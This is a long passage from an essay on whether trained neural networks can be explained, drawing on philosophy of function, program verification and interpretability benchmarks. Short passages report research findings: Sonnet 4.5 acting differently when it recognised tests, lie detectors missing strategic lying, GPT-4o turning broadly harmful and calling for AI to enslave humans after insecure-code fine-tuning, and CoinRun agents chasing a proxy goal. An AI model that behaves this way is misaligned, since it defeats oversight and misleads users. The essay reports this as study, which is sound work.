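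Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but thinks that turning internal activity into text is going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one model puts a pattern of activity into words and another tries to rebuild the pattern from the words. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

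The team still seeks explanations. It is keeping its basic research on model cognition and on how training generalises, and it wants to describe models at several levels of abstraction. Investigating why a model broke into a computer also means looking for an explanation, but of one event rather than a whole network.

### Wolfram's argument from irreducible computation

In his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram comes closer to saying that full explanation is unattainable. His argument depends on what he calls computational irreducibility. An irreducible process has no shortcut of the kind an equation provides for an ideal pendulum, so the only way to find out what it does in a million steps is to go through them.

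Wolfram concludes that a trained network typically works by a complicated computation that "just happens" to succeed, and that people can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of it. He reasons that even very simple programs often behave irreducibly, and that training selects computations that give the right answers, whether or not anyone could follow them.

Wolfram supports the second premise with systems simple enough to draw. One is a grid whose top row is white except for a single black cell. Each position in the later rows gets its colour from the row above by one of two rules. The goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The first rule copies a lone black cell straight down and the second erases it, so an engineer could easily reach the goal by using the first rule everywhere except at the position where the pattern should end.

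Wolfram instead changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept only the changes that didn't make the result worse. This also produced patterns that lasted 50 steps. Different runs produced different patterns, a few of them simple but most intricate and without a recognisable plan. The search would not normally find the engineer's solution.

But a process can be irreducible and still have an explanation. Programmers can say what each line of a chess program is for and why the program tends to find good moves, even if they have to run it to learn which move it will make. Irreducibility rules out a quick prediction of the result, which is only one thing people want from an explanation.

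The grid is also a poor model of training in that the only target is to last 50 steps. There is nothing to generalise to, so a tangled solution is as good as a tidy one. A useful network has to generalise, which can favour a tidy method such as the one the addition network learned.

Wolfram also trained grids on examples of a mathematical function and reports that he saw no "identifiable mechanism" in those either. This is better evidence, but the seven weights of the exclusive-or network also looked meaningless until somebody found a description that fitted them.

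Wolfram does expect "limited pockets" of reducibility, where short descriptions work. Curve detectors and the threshold at which training becomes unstable might be examples. Researchers have to look to find out how much of a network lies in such pockets, and some are now optimistic. Cammarata, who co-authored the work on curve detectors, reports in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer of an improved version of InceptionV1 are easy to interpret.

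### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

A paper of March 2026 makes a bolder claim. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares language models with expert systems. To build these programs, which were popular in the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as "if … then" rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

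1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of rules that people can read describes what the model does on every input.
3. A set of rules that people can read is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that such rules can't capture.

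The weakness is in the move from step 3 to step 4. The history behind step 4 concerns rules that people managed to write after talking to experts, but step 3 covers every readable set of rules, including those nobody has written. One such set already matches a language model exactly. It lists the model's billions of arithmetic steps, such as multiplying a number by a weight and adding the results, and anyone can read each one. If Cheng replied that nobody could follow such a long list, the proof would show only that there is no short set of rules, which Lillicrap and Kording had already suspected. Also, even if rules must leave something out, it doesn't follow that they leave out everything valuable.

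Cheng argues that no set of separate rules, however long, can in principle capture variables that are continuously coupled. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force he applies and much else, all of which depend on each other. But physicists routinely describe coupled variables. In Newton's theory, a short equation gives the pull on each planet at every moment from the positions of all the others. Neural networks also aren't strictly continuous, since they run on digital computers. Wolfram found that a small network still worked after its weights were rounded to a limited set of values.

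Cheng also argues that language models could not explain themselves, on the grounds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. This misstates the theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Gödel's proof relies on the system's ability to describe its own rules.

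Even if Cheng is right that no rules a person could follow would reproduce a language model, it might still be possible to explain one. People don't learn to ride a bicycle by following written rules, but we have a good explanation of how they stay upright. They steer into a fall, which brings the wheels back under their weight. Knowing this isn't enough to ride a bicycle, but it lets someone predict that a rider will soon fall over if the handlebars are locked.

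Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model it describes must be wrong on some inputs. Many good explanations are wrong in some cases. The ideal gas law is inaccurate at very high pressures, but it still explains why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day.

Even a sound version of the proof would therefore rule out only explanations that match a model on every input. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, especially for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots. Cheng uses Watt's steam engine to argue that practice comes before theory and may stay ahead of it permanently, but theory did catch up with the steam engine.

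### Relying on a network in new conditions

People who trust a network without a full explanation usually rely on its record of accurate predictions. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that there is a trade-off between prediction and understanding. A neuroscientist can often predict brain activity more accurately with a trained network than with a traditional model, but the network is harder to understand. On her account, a model doesn't have to be strictly true to provide understanding, so a simplified model may provide more of it than an accurate one. Crook and Kaestner agree that a model complex enough for real tasks won't allow simple statements about each of its stages, but they are less worried than Chirimuuta about what this means for understanding.

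Accurate prediction can also be less useful than it looks. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that astronomers predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years using epicycles, circles that move along other circles, although the planets don't move that way. It also describes a transformer that learned to predict planets' movements in simulated orbits without discovering the laws that govern them.

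Newton's law of gravity shows what such a network is missing. An object near the ground accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second per second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second per second. Calculating the acceleration from the size and period of the Moon's orbit gives the same figure. A record of falling apples, however long, would not have justified that prediction by itself.

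Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses gravity to make a similar comparison. Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (well-tested scientific knowledge) and operational rigour (reliable performance), and argues that modern AI has put performance first. Researchers can predict that more computation will tend to improve a network, or that a network retrained on new data will forget some of what it learned. But Nguyen finds that such predictions usually hold only in closely related settings. Even conclusions about which method is best often change with the experiment. Nguyen still calls much of this experimentation "alchemical", nearly nine years after Rahimi's speech.

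This is a strong reply to the view that engineering needs no explanation, but a weaker one to the view that it doesn't need *full* explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They could rely on its record because new patients were much like earlier ones.

Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested, so its perfect score was poor evidence of how it would treat real users. Researchers discovered this by finding that the model was recognising the tests and checking that explanation with an intervention, without needing to explain the rest of the network.

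Google DeepMind's researchers warn that proxy tasks can fail in the same way. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying could score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions, then miss a model that lies strategically. Its users would not foresee this unless they knew what the detector was responding to.

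## Whether the designer's purpose and plan are needed

The pessimistic argument depends on two premises: that knowing a program means knowing its goal and the reason for each part, and that people learn these from whoever made it. Written programs can be used to test the second premise, because their programmers sometimes lose track of them, disappear or hide. Living organs can be used to test both premises, because nobody designed them.

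### Programs that outgrow their programmers

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attacked the belief that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Minsky (1967) described Warren Teitelman's program for the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. When the first version let missionaries get eaten, Teitelman typed in "advice" that the part of the program that measured progress should reject such positions. A programmer could do this without knowing much about how that part worked. But earlier advice might stop the program from using that part in some situations, and a missionary would still get eaten.

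The programmer could then study the whole program and repair it properly, or guess at the problem and add more advice. According to Minsky, someone who keeps adding half-understood patches eventually "begins to hope instead of know". If several people patch the same program, none of them understands all of it. "There isn't any one programmer", Minsky wrote, so the program isn't simply following anyone's instructions.

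Such programs are a problem for the claim that knowledge of a program comes from its designers, because their designers don't have that knowledge. Somebody had a reason for adding each patch, but the programmers can't explain how the patches interact. With a trained network, the programmers lack that explanation and also have no reasons for the individual weights.

Minsky's essay also shows, apparently by accident, what a purpose adds. It includes a method for finding square roots, which in the notation of the earlier examples reads:

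```
r = 1
v = 1
while abs(v) > 0.001:
    r = (r + x / r) / 2
    v = x - r * r
print(v)
```

If *x* is 2, *r* goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, while the error *v* shrinks to −0.000006. Minsky says that the program computes a square root, but in the revised text of the essay the last line prints *v* instead of *r*. Anyone can work out from the steps that *r* approaches the root and *v* approaches zero, but printing *v* is a mistake only because the program is for finding roots. A reader who didn't know the program's purpose might still suspect a mistake, because the program improves *r* on every pass and then discards it.

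### Trust, proof and experiment

Hoare had hoped that people would come to trust programs by proving them correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only after they have explained its proof to colleagues, who retell it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, bringing errors to light. Nobody would do this for a 20,000-line proof that a 300-line program is correct. Real specifications are also long and constantly changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay.

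De Millo and colleagues thought people trust software as they trust bridges, because it has held up in use. One of their examples was Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a procedure that reorders large tables of numbers so computers can solve equations more efficiently. For years, programmers knew from tests and daily use that it was far better than the plain Cuthill-McKee procedure, but nobody could show why. The procedure had an author and a purpose, so a program can have both without anyone being able to explain why it works.

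Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor*. He agreed with some of their observations but thought that they had picked the most naive supporters of verification as their opponents. They had also predicted that no proof of a large real-life program would ever succeed, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have proved that all its functions meet their specification. They still test its speed, the code that the proofs assume is correct, and whether the specified behaviour is what people wanted. De Millo and colleagues had anticipated this last test, pointing out that a proof can't cover the step from an informal wish to a formal specification.

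The philosopher James Fetzer objected to verification for a different reason. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs, which cause events in physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise replied the following year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, where he compared verification with other applied mathematics. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and people have to learn from experience how well the model fits, as they do when engineers calculate the load on a bridge. Paulson agrees with Barwise, and thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing.

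If Barwise and Paulson are right, knowledge of a written program is partly empirical too. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who did pioneering work on AI in the 1950s, had said so in their 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, where they called every new program an experiment. But they thought researchers could learn a lot from one experiment, because programs are "artifacts that have been designed" and people can look inside them. Researchers wouldn't need a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to find out why it ended up with too many possibilities to search, because they could read the program and watch a few runs.

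The pessimist can reply that although Newell and Simon studied programs by experiment, perhaps they learned so quickly because the programs contained a designer's plan for them to find.

### Working backwards from machine code

Compiling a program into machine code usually removes the programmer's comments and most of the names, and it can also remove the plan. Some compilers would replace the three lines of the exclusive-or program with a single instruction, since most processors have one for exclusive or. The machine would then never compute "both" or "either". A programmer who correctly explained the purpose of every line could therefore still be wrong about what the machine does.

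People who have only a program's machine code have to reconstruct how the program works from that code. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software whose creators had good reason to hide its purpose. Analysts at Symantec translated its code back into readable instructions and found that it attacked industrial controllers made by Siemens. One attack began only if the controllers were running certain motor drives at 807 to 1,210 cycles per second. Stuxnet then raised the frequency to 1,410, dropped it to 2 and later set it to 1,064.

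Nothing in the instructions showed what the motors were turning. Other analysts recognised 1,064 cycles per second as the normal setting for the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Such sudden changes could wreck those centrifuges. So people learned the steps from the code alone and worked out the purpose by combining the steps with facts about the world, without needing to ask the programmers about either.

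But people designed Stuxnet, and the analysts relied on that. They could look for the loops, subroutines and standard components that programmers use, and assume that most parts had a purpose. Their success shows that people can understand a program without help from its designers, but it doesn't show that they could understand one that nobody designed.

### Simulations and networks in particle physics

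Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use both written programs and trained networks, often for the same kind of task. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, compared how hard each is to understand. The simulations for ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments, can involve about a million lines of code written by many people, and the documentation is often sloppy. Nobody can review every step, and there are too many developers to ask.

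Boge and Grünke argue that physicists nevertheless understand these simulations fairly well, partly because they wrote each piece on purpose and based it on some model of the physics. In their example, one part of the simulation calculates the violent collision between particles, and another calculates the shower of further particles that follows. Sometimes both can produce the same final result, so the simulation would count it twice. People who know what each part is for can see the overlap, and they have added a rule that rejects the duplicates.

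Size also makes networks hard to follow. A network with five hidden layers of 300 units each has 300^5, or about 2.4 trillion, routes by which a signal can pass from the first of these layers to the last. Boge and Grünke find a further difficulty in training itself, since nobody directs the individual changes it makes or can reconstruct them from the finished weights.

That is true, but people may not need to retrace the changes. Boge and Grünke describe an experiment by Spencer Chang and colleagues, published in 2018, that tested what a finished network relied on. The network's task was to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. The researchers weighted the collisions so that the two groups no longer differed in mass, as calculated from the particles that came out. The network then did no better than guessing, so it must have been relying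 almost entirely on mass. In a second version of the test, the network still did somewhat better than guessing after the mass difference was removed, until the researchers also removed information about the angles at which particles emerged.

The researchers learned this without consulting a plan of the network, but they knew the physics of the simulated particle, so they knew which quantities to try. Boge and Grünke warn that the method would be less helpful if a network detected an unexpected phenomenon, because physicists might not think of the right quantity. They add that this is an old problem in science. Johann Balmer, for example, found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits decades before anyone could explain it.

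### Code that people request but do not write

In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Petricek suggested that someone knows, or once knew, why each part of an ordinary program is there. This is no longer a safe assumption, because language models now write a great deal of code. The person who asks for this code supplies its purpose but not its plan, much like someone who trains a network.

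*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code produced in different ways. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with the help of a language model, and read the description of a third task without writing any code. The researchers then planted four errors in each person's own two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

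| Who produced the code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking | Found errors noticed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| The participant, with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Someone or something else | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | not applicable |

People who had built a program therefore knew it better, and much of their advantage came from remembering it. But people found two-thirds of the errors in code they had never seen before. Building a program helps people understand it, but it isn't necessary.

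The experiment can't show whether people can understand code without knowing its purpose, because every participant had the task description. The tasks were also very small, and the gap between handwritten and AI-assisted code was only just statistically significant. Using the language model saved about ten minutes of programming on average, and several participants admitted they had barely checked what it wrote. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Another found the ready-made code easier to follow than the AI-assisted code and thought this was because a person had written it, but a language model had written both.

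Larger tasks may separate purpose from understanding more clearly. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but they did no better on questions about the application, such as what would happen if someone removed a block of code. This is a little surprising, because they had already worked with the application once. The students who understood the application best switched from writing code to rereading it 4.7 times as often as the others. With so few students, it is hard to say whether rereading improved their understanding or the better students did more of it.

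In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Oertel and colleagues asked students to recall their own code, explain what pieces of it were for and predict what would happen if it changed. They report that students who had used a coding agent, which does more of the work by itself, scored substantially lower on recall and purpose than those who had used a chatbot. The agent users knew what the whole program was for, since they had asked for it, but that didn't tell them what its parts were for.

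### What a heart is for

All these programs have a human or artificial author. Philosophers usually start with the heart when they ask whether parts that nobody designed can have functions. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but most people would say that only pumping is its function.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On this account, the function of *X* is *Z* if *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from *X* being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Although the definition doesn't mention anyone's intention, it also fits a corkscrew, which is in the drawer because it opens bottles.

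Ruth Millikan developed a stricter version in the 1980s. Roughly, a part has a "proper function" if it descends from earlier parts that were copied because of what they did. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well lived to have offspring with similar hearts. Because of this history, a heart that can't pump is defective, even though nobody wrote a specification for it.

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a definition of function that leaves out history. People choose an ability of the whole system, break it down into simpler abilities, and call each part's contribution its function. The heart's function is then to pump if they are explaining how oxygen reaches the muscles, but to make a noise if they are explaining how doctors diagnose faulty valves with a stethoscope. Critics object that this definition counts too many effects as functions. It also has trouble accounting for failure, because a heart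 that has stopped contributes nothing to the circulation and so seems to have no function to fail at.

But Cummins's account matches the way people often make discoveries. William Harvey published his case for the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin explained natural selection. In modern figures, a resting heart pumps about 70 millilitres per beat at about 70 beats a minute, or 4.9 litres a minute, which is roughly all the blood in the body. The body could not make that much new blood from food every minute, so the same blood must keep coming round. Harvey used much lower figures but reasoned in the same way. He believed that God had designed the heart, but he had no plan to consult and knew nothing of how hearts had evolved. He worked out the heart's contribution from measurements and dissections.

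### The function of a trained unit

Cummins's account applies to a trained network without much trouble, because researchers only have to choose the ability they want to explain. In the trained exclusive-or network, the hidden unit contributes by switching the output off when neither input is active. Holding the unit at zero confirmed this.

Wright's account requires more, because the unit has to be there *because* of its contribution. We can check this with the rule for changing weights. Suppose that the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit has so far reached only −5, and that the other six numbers already have their final values. When neither input is active, the hidden unit sends 0.90 and the output is 0.86 instead of the target of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the correction to the weight is

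0.5 × (0.1 − 0.86) × 0.12 × 0.90 ≈ −0.04

where 0.12 is the output multiplied by one minus the output. When one input is active, the hidden unit sends only about 0.01, and the correction is about +0.00001. When both are active, it is smaller still. Almost all the pressure that drives the weight down towards its final value of −9.4 therefore comes from the case in which neither input is active. The weight is strongly negative because that switches the output off in this case, which is what Wright's formula asks for.

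The pessimist's best argument was that such a number has a history but no purpose. If Wright is correct, this kind of history is enough to give it a function. The pessimist can still insist that real purposes require intentions, but by that standard the heart has no purpose either, and people can still explain how it works.

Millikan's account fits less well, since a network's weights don't usually descend from those of earlier networks. Justin Garson has proposed a broader version, which requires only that some parts of a system last longer than others because of what they do. This would cover connections in the brain that survive because they are useful. It might also cover weights, although gradient descent adjusts each weight directly rather than selecting among competing ones.

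Wright's formula also counts too many effects as functions. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's total is negative for every training example, the corrections to its incoming weights are all zero, and further corrections can't make it active again. Such a unit stays as it is because it always outputs zero, but it would be odd to call that its function. We could exclude such cases by requiring that the effect helped to lower the loss. Researchers would then need evidence from training for each part, because a weight may also just keep its random starting value. Most studies of circuits show what a part contributes to the finished network, which supports a function only in Cummins's sense.

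A related objection concerns what a network represents. Boge and Grünke cite philosophers who hold that a thing represents something only if someone intends it to, and they conclude that a network represents a mathematical function only to the people who use it. Researchers could accept this and still predict what will go wrong if they remove a curve detector from the network.

### Whether the loss supplies the missing goal

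People do write down a goal for a trained network, which is to lower its loss. This goal gives them a standard for judging the whole network and helps explain why some of its parts are there. But the loss depends only on what the network does with its training examples, so two procedures that give the same answers on those examples get the same loss, even if they would behave quite differently on other inputs.

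Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a 2022 paper. They trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, so the networks received a reward for reaching the coin instead of a loss for wrong answers. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character still handled the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

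The designers wanted the network to get the coin, and they rewarded it only for doing so. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and the network learned something closer to "get to the right-hand end". Someone who relied on the designers' stated purpose would have misunderstood the network. Researchers showed this by moving the coin, without examining the network's weights. When they placed the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels, networks headed for the end instead of the coin noticeably less often.

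Philosophers have discussed the same problem in frogs. A frog will snap at almost any small, dark, moving object, and in the ponds where frogs evolved, such objects were mostly flies. Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's detector is for catching flies or for catching small dark things, because frogs that caught one also caught the other. An experimenter can observe that a frog snaps at a pellet, but whether the snap is an error depends on which description of the function one prefers. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the CoinRun network was "for" reaching coins or reaching the end of the level, although there is a fact about where it sends the character.

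In a more recent case, reported in February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The training loss measured only how well the model predicted these answers. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a small set of questions chosen to reveal such behaviour, it gave answers of this kind about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

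The researchers then repeated the training with the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This time the model did not give harmful answers to other questions. The target answers were the same in both versions, so describing the goal as "write this flawed code" leaves out the reason for the request, which made the difference. The result suggests that the model had learned something more general from the first version, such as acting like someone who deceives people. The loss can't confirm this hypothesis about the inside of the model.

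### Which premises survive

People need some goal to judge whether a system is working correctly, as the last line of Minsky's program shows, but it needn't be the designer's. A hospital can decide that a network should detect tumours and call it faulty when it misses one, whatever its makers intended. To explain what a part contributes, people need only choose which of the system's abilities they want to understand.

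Designers are the best source of knowledge about a program when they have kept track of it. They can often explain in a sentence the kind of thing that took Stuxnet's analysts months to work out, and a physicist who knows what each part of a simulation is for can see problems that would be hard to find by testing. So the premise that people learn about programs from their designers describes a quick and reliable way to learn, but not the only possible one.

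Nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so researchers have no existing account of it to start from. Unlike the analysts of Stuxnet, they also can't assume that most parts are there to do a job, so they have to establish each part's function by experiment. If the training examples never separated two possible goals, researchers may learn exactly what a network does and still be unable to say which of the two goals it was for.

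## Whether the methods find the right answer when it is known

Researchers who explain part of a trained network have no designer's plan to check their explanation against. But they can test their methods on systems that somebody already understands and see whether they find the right answer. They have done this with a computer chip, neural networks built to run a known program, networks that have learned nothing, and a language model that its makers secretly trained to pursue an odd goal.

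### A chip that ran Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses circuits such as adders to change the numbers in its registers, small stores of memory on the chip. The adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording therefore knew what a good explanation would look like and could judge how close each method came to it.

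Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the circuits under a microscope and worked out the connections between 3,510 transistors. Their simulation was accurate enough to run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour of the chip. They could record or change any transistor.

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

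| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 6502 went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong came out, so none of its transistors can have been put there for the game. But someone who got the same result from a brain might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors do simple, general jobs. If one helped an adder carry a digit, and only Donkey Kong happened to need that carry before its first picture, disabling that transistor would stop only that game.

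The other methods gave similarly misleading results. An algorithm that sorted some of the chip's transistors by their connections found several types, but physically there is only one. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they picked out was directly involved in setting the brightness. The average activity of whole regions showed rhythms somewhat like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

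Two methods did somewhat better. One tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The other method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six overlapping patterns. Two of the patterns followed the chip's clock signals, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they explain very little about how the chip processes information.

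Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal real structure without explaining the chip, and that more data wouldn't help, since they already had all of it. They agree that people should be careful about generalising from a processor to a brain, but point out that many of the differences between the two should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has few parts, all of one type, and does exactly the same thing every time.

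A better objection is that the experiments were crude. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied only the first ten seconds of each one, and they didn't control which instructions the chip ran. They call their own use of the methods naive. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known to expect them.

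People who study neural networks can usually meet both conditions, because they choose every input and can start from a hypothesis. The trained exclusive-or network shows why this matters. Removing its hidden unit and checking only whether the network still computed exclusive or would show that the unit was necessary. Researchers had to check the four inputs separately to learn that the unit detects "neither".

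The chip also shows that if these methods fail on a trained network, that is weak evidence that there is nothing in it to find. The chip's designers had a reason for every part, and the methods still missed nearly all of those reasons.

### Turning a program into weights

A processor is a rather distant model of a neural network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built closer ones with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that has only operations a transformer's layers can carry out.

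One of their programs reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. It marks each *x* with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the string "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into a layer of units that works as a lookup table. It turns the averaging step into an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. The finished network keeps 14 numbers for each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

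Every weight in such a network was set for a known reason, as in the hand-set exclusive-or network, so researchers can compare an interpretability method's output with the program. But these networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored separately, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues made some of them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the numbers at each position into a smaller space. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition.

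### Training a network to follow a program

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks that had known circuits but resembled normally trained ones. They trained new networks to carry out the same steps as programs that Tracr had compiled, not just to give the same answers.

Gupta and colleagues did this by swapping parts of the computation between inputs. For example, when the program that counts *x*s is given "xaa", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and the last fraction is 1/3. For "xxa", the marks are 1, 1, 0 and the last fraction is 2/3. If the program works on "xaa" but uses the marks from "xxa", it should answer 2/3. During training, they chose a part of the network to hold the marks, made the same swap there, and penalised the network if it answered anything but 2/3. They also swapped parts that weren't supposed to be involved, and penalised the network if the answer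 moved away from 1/3. Without this second penalty, the other parts often affected the answer too.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 of which come from Tracr programs. The other uses a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

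InterpBench networks resemble ordinary ones in some respects. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights have nearly the same spread of values as those of a network trained only to give correct answers. Accuracy also fell in a similar way in both kinds of network when an automatic method removed parts it judged unimportant. But InterpBench networks are tiny, and each performs a single task.

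The planted circuits may also not be the complete answer. Swapping the parts outside them, or replacing those parts' activity with its average, had almost no effect, but setting the activity to zero sometimes had a large one. In one network, setting a typical part outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, but add that many researchers consider setting activity to zero unreliable. A part of a network may never be at zero in normal use, so forcing it there can disrupt everything that depends on it. The exclusive-or network didn't have this problem, because its hidden unit is already close to zero for three of the four inputs.

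### How well search methods do

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. One, ACDC, works backwards from the output and discards a connection if replacing its signal hardly changes the result. The other methods use gradients, either to estimate the importance of every connection at once or to learn which parts can be left out. The researchers measured how reliably each method ranked connections inside the planted circuit above those outside it.

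ACDC did best overall, although an improved version of one of the gradient methods was statistically indistinguishable from it. Earlier researchers had tested ACDC and a method called subnetwork probing against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and had found no clear difference. With planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better, and a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. But on one network, all but one of the other methods beat ACDC. The gradients in these networks were also unusually small, which may have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Perhaps they were small because training had continued until every swap gave the right result.

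These results set a minimum standard. A method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large language model, but a method that succeeds may still fail on the larger model.

A search method can also go wrong because of the score it uses to choose between candidates. That score is usually faithfulness, measured here by keeping a circuit, replacing the other signals in the network, and checking how closely the output matches the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced more of the network's answers on new inputs.

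Geng and colleagues had four methods search for circuits in ordinary language models, replacing the signals outside the circuit with signals from a different input. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the worse circuit got the higher score. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. With 100 test inputs run three times each, one point is about three answers. Replacing the other signals with zeros could lead to much larger losses. In one InterpBench network, they compared the planted circuit with altered versions of it, and the worse circuit got the higher score 72 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 61 points.

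Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals caused the wrong rankings by putting the remaining parts in conditions that never normally occur. To test this, they selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the conditions matter, but it doesn't establish that the better circuit in each pair was the network's actual mechanism. They counted a circuit as better if it matched more of the network's answers, and they measured that with replaced signals too.

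Their figures also show why circuits that people found by hand are a poor standard for judging other methods. In the same test, the published circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John reproduced 99 per cent of the model's answers. The published circuit for completing the documentation of a Python program reproduced only 34 per cent, and several automatic methods did better.

### From planted circuits to learned ones

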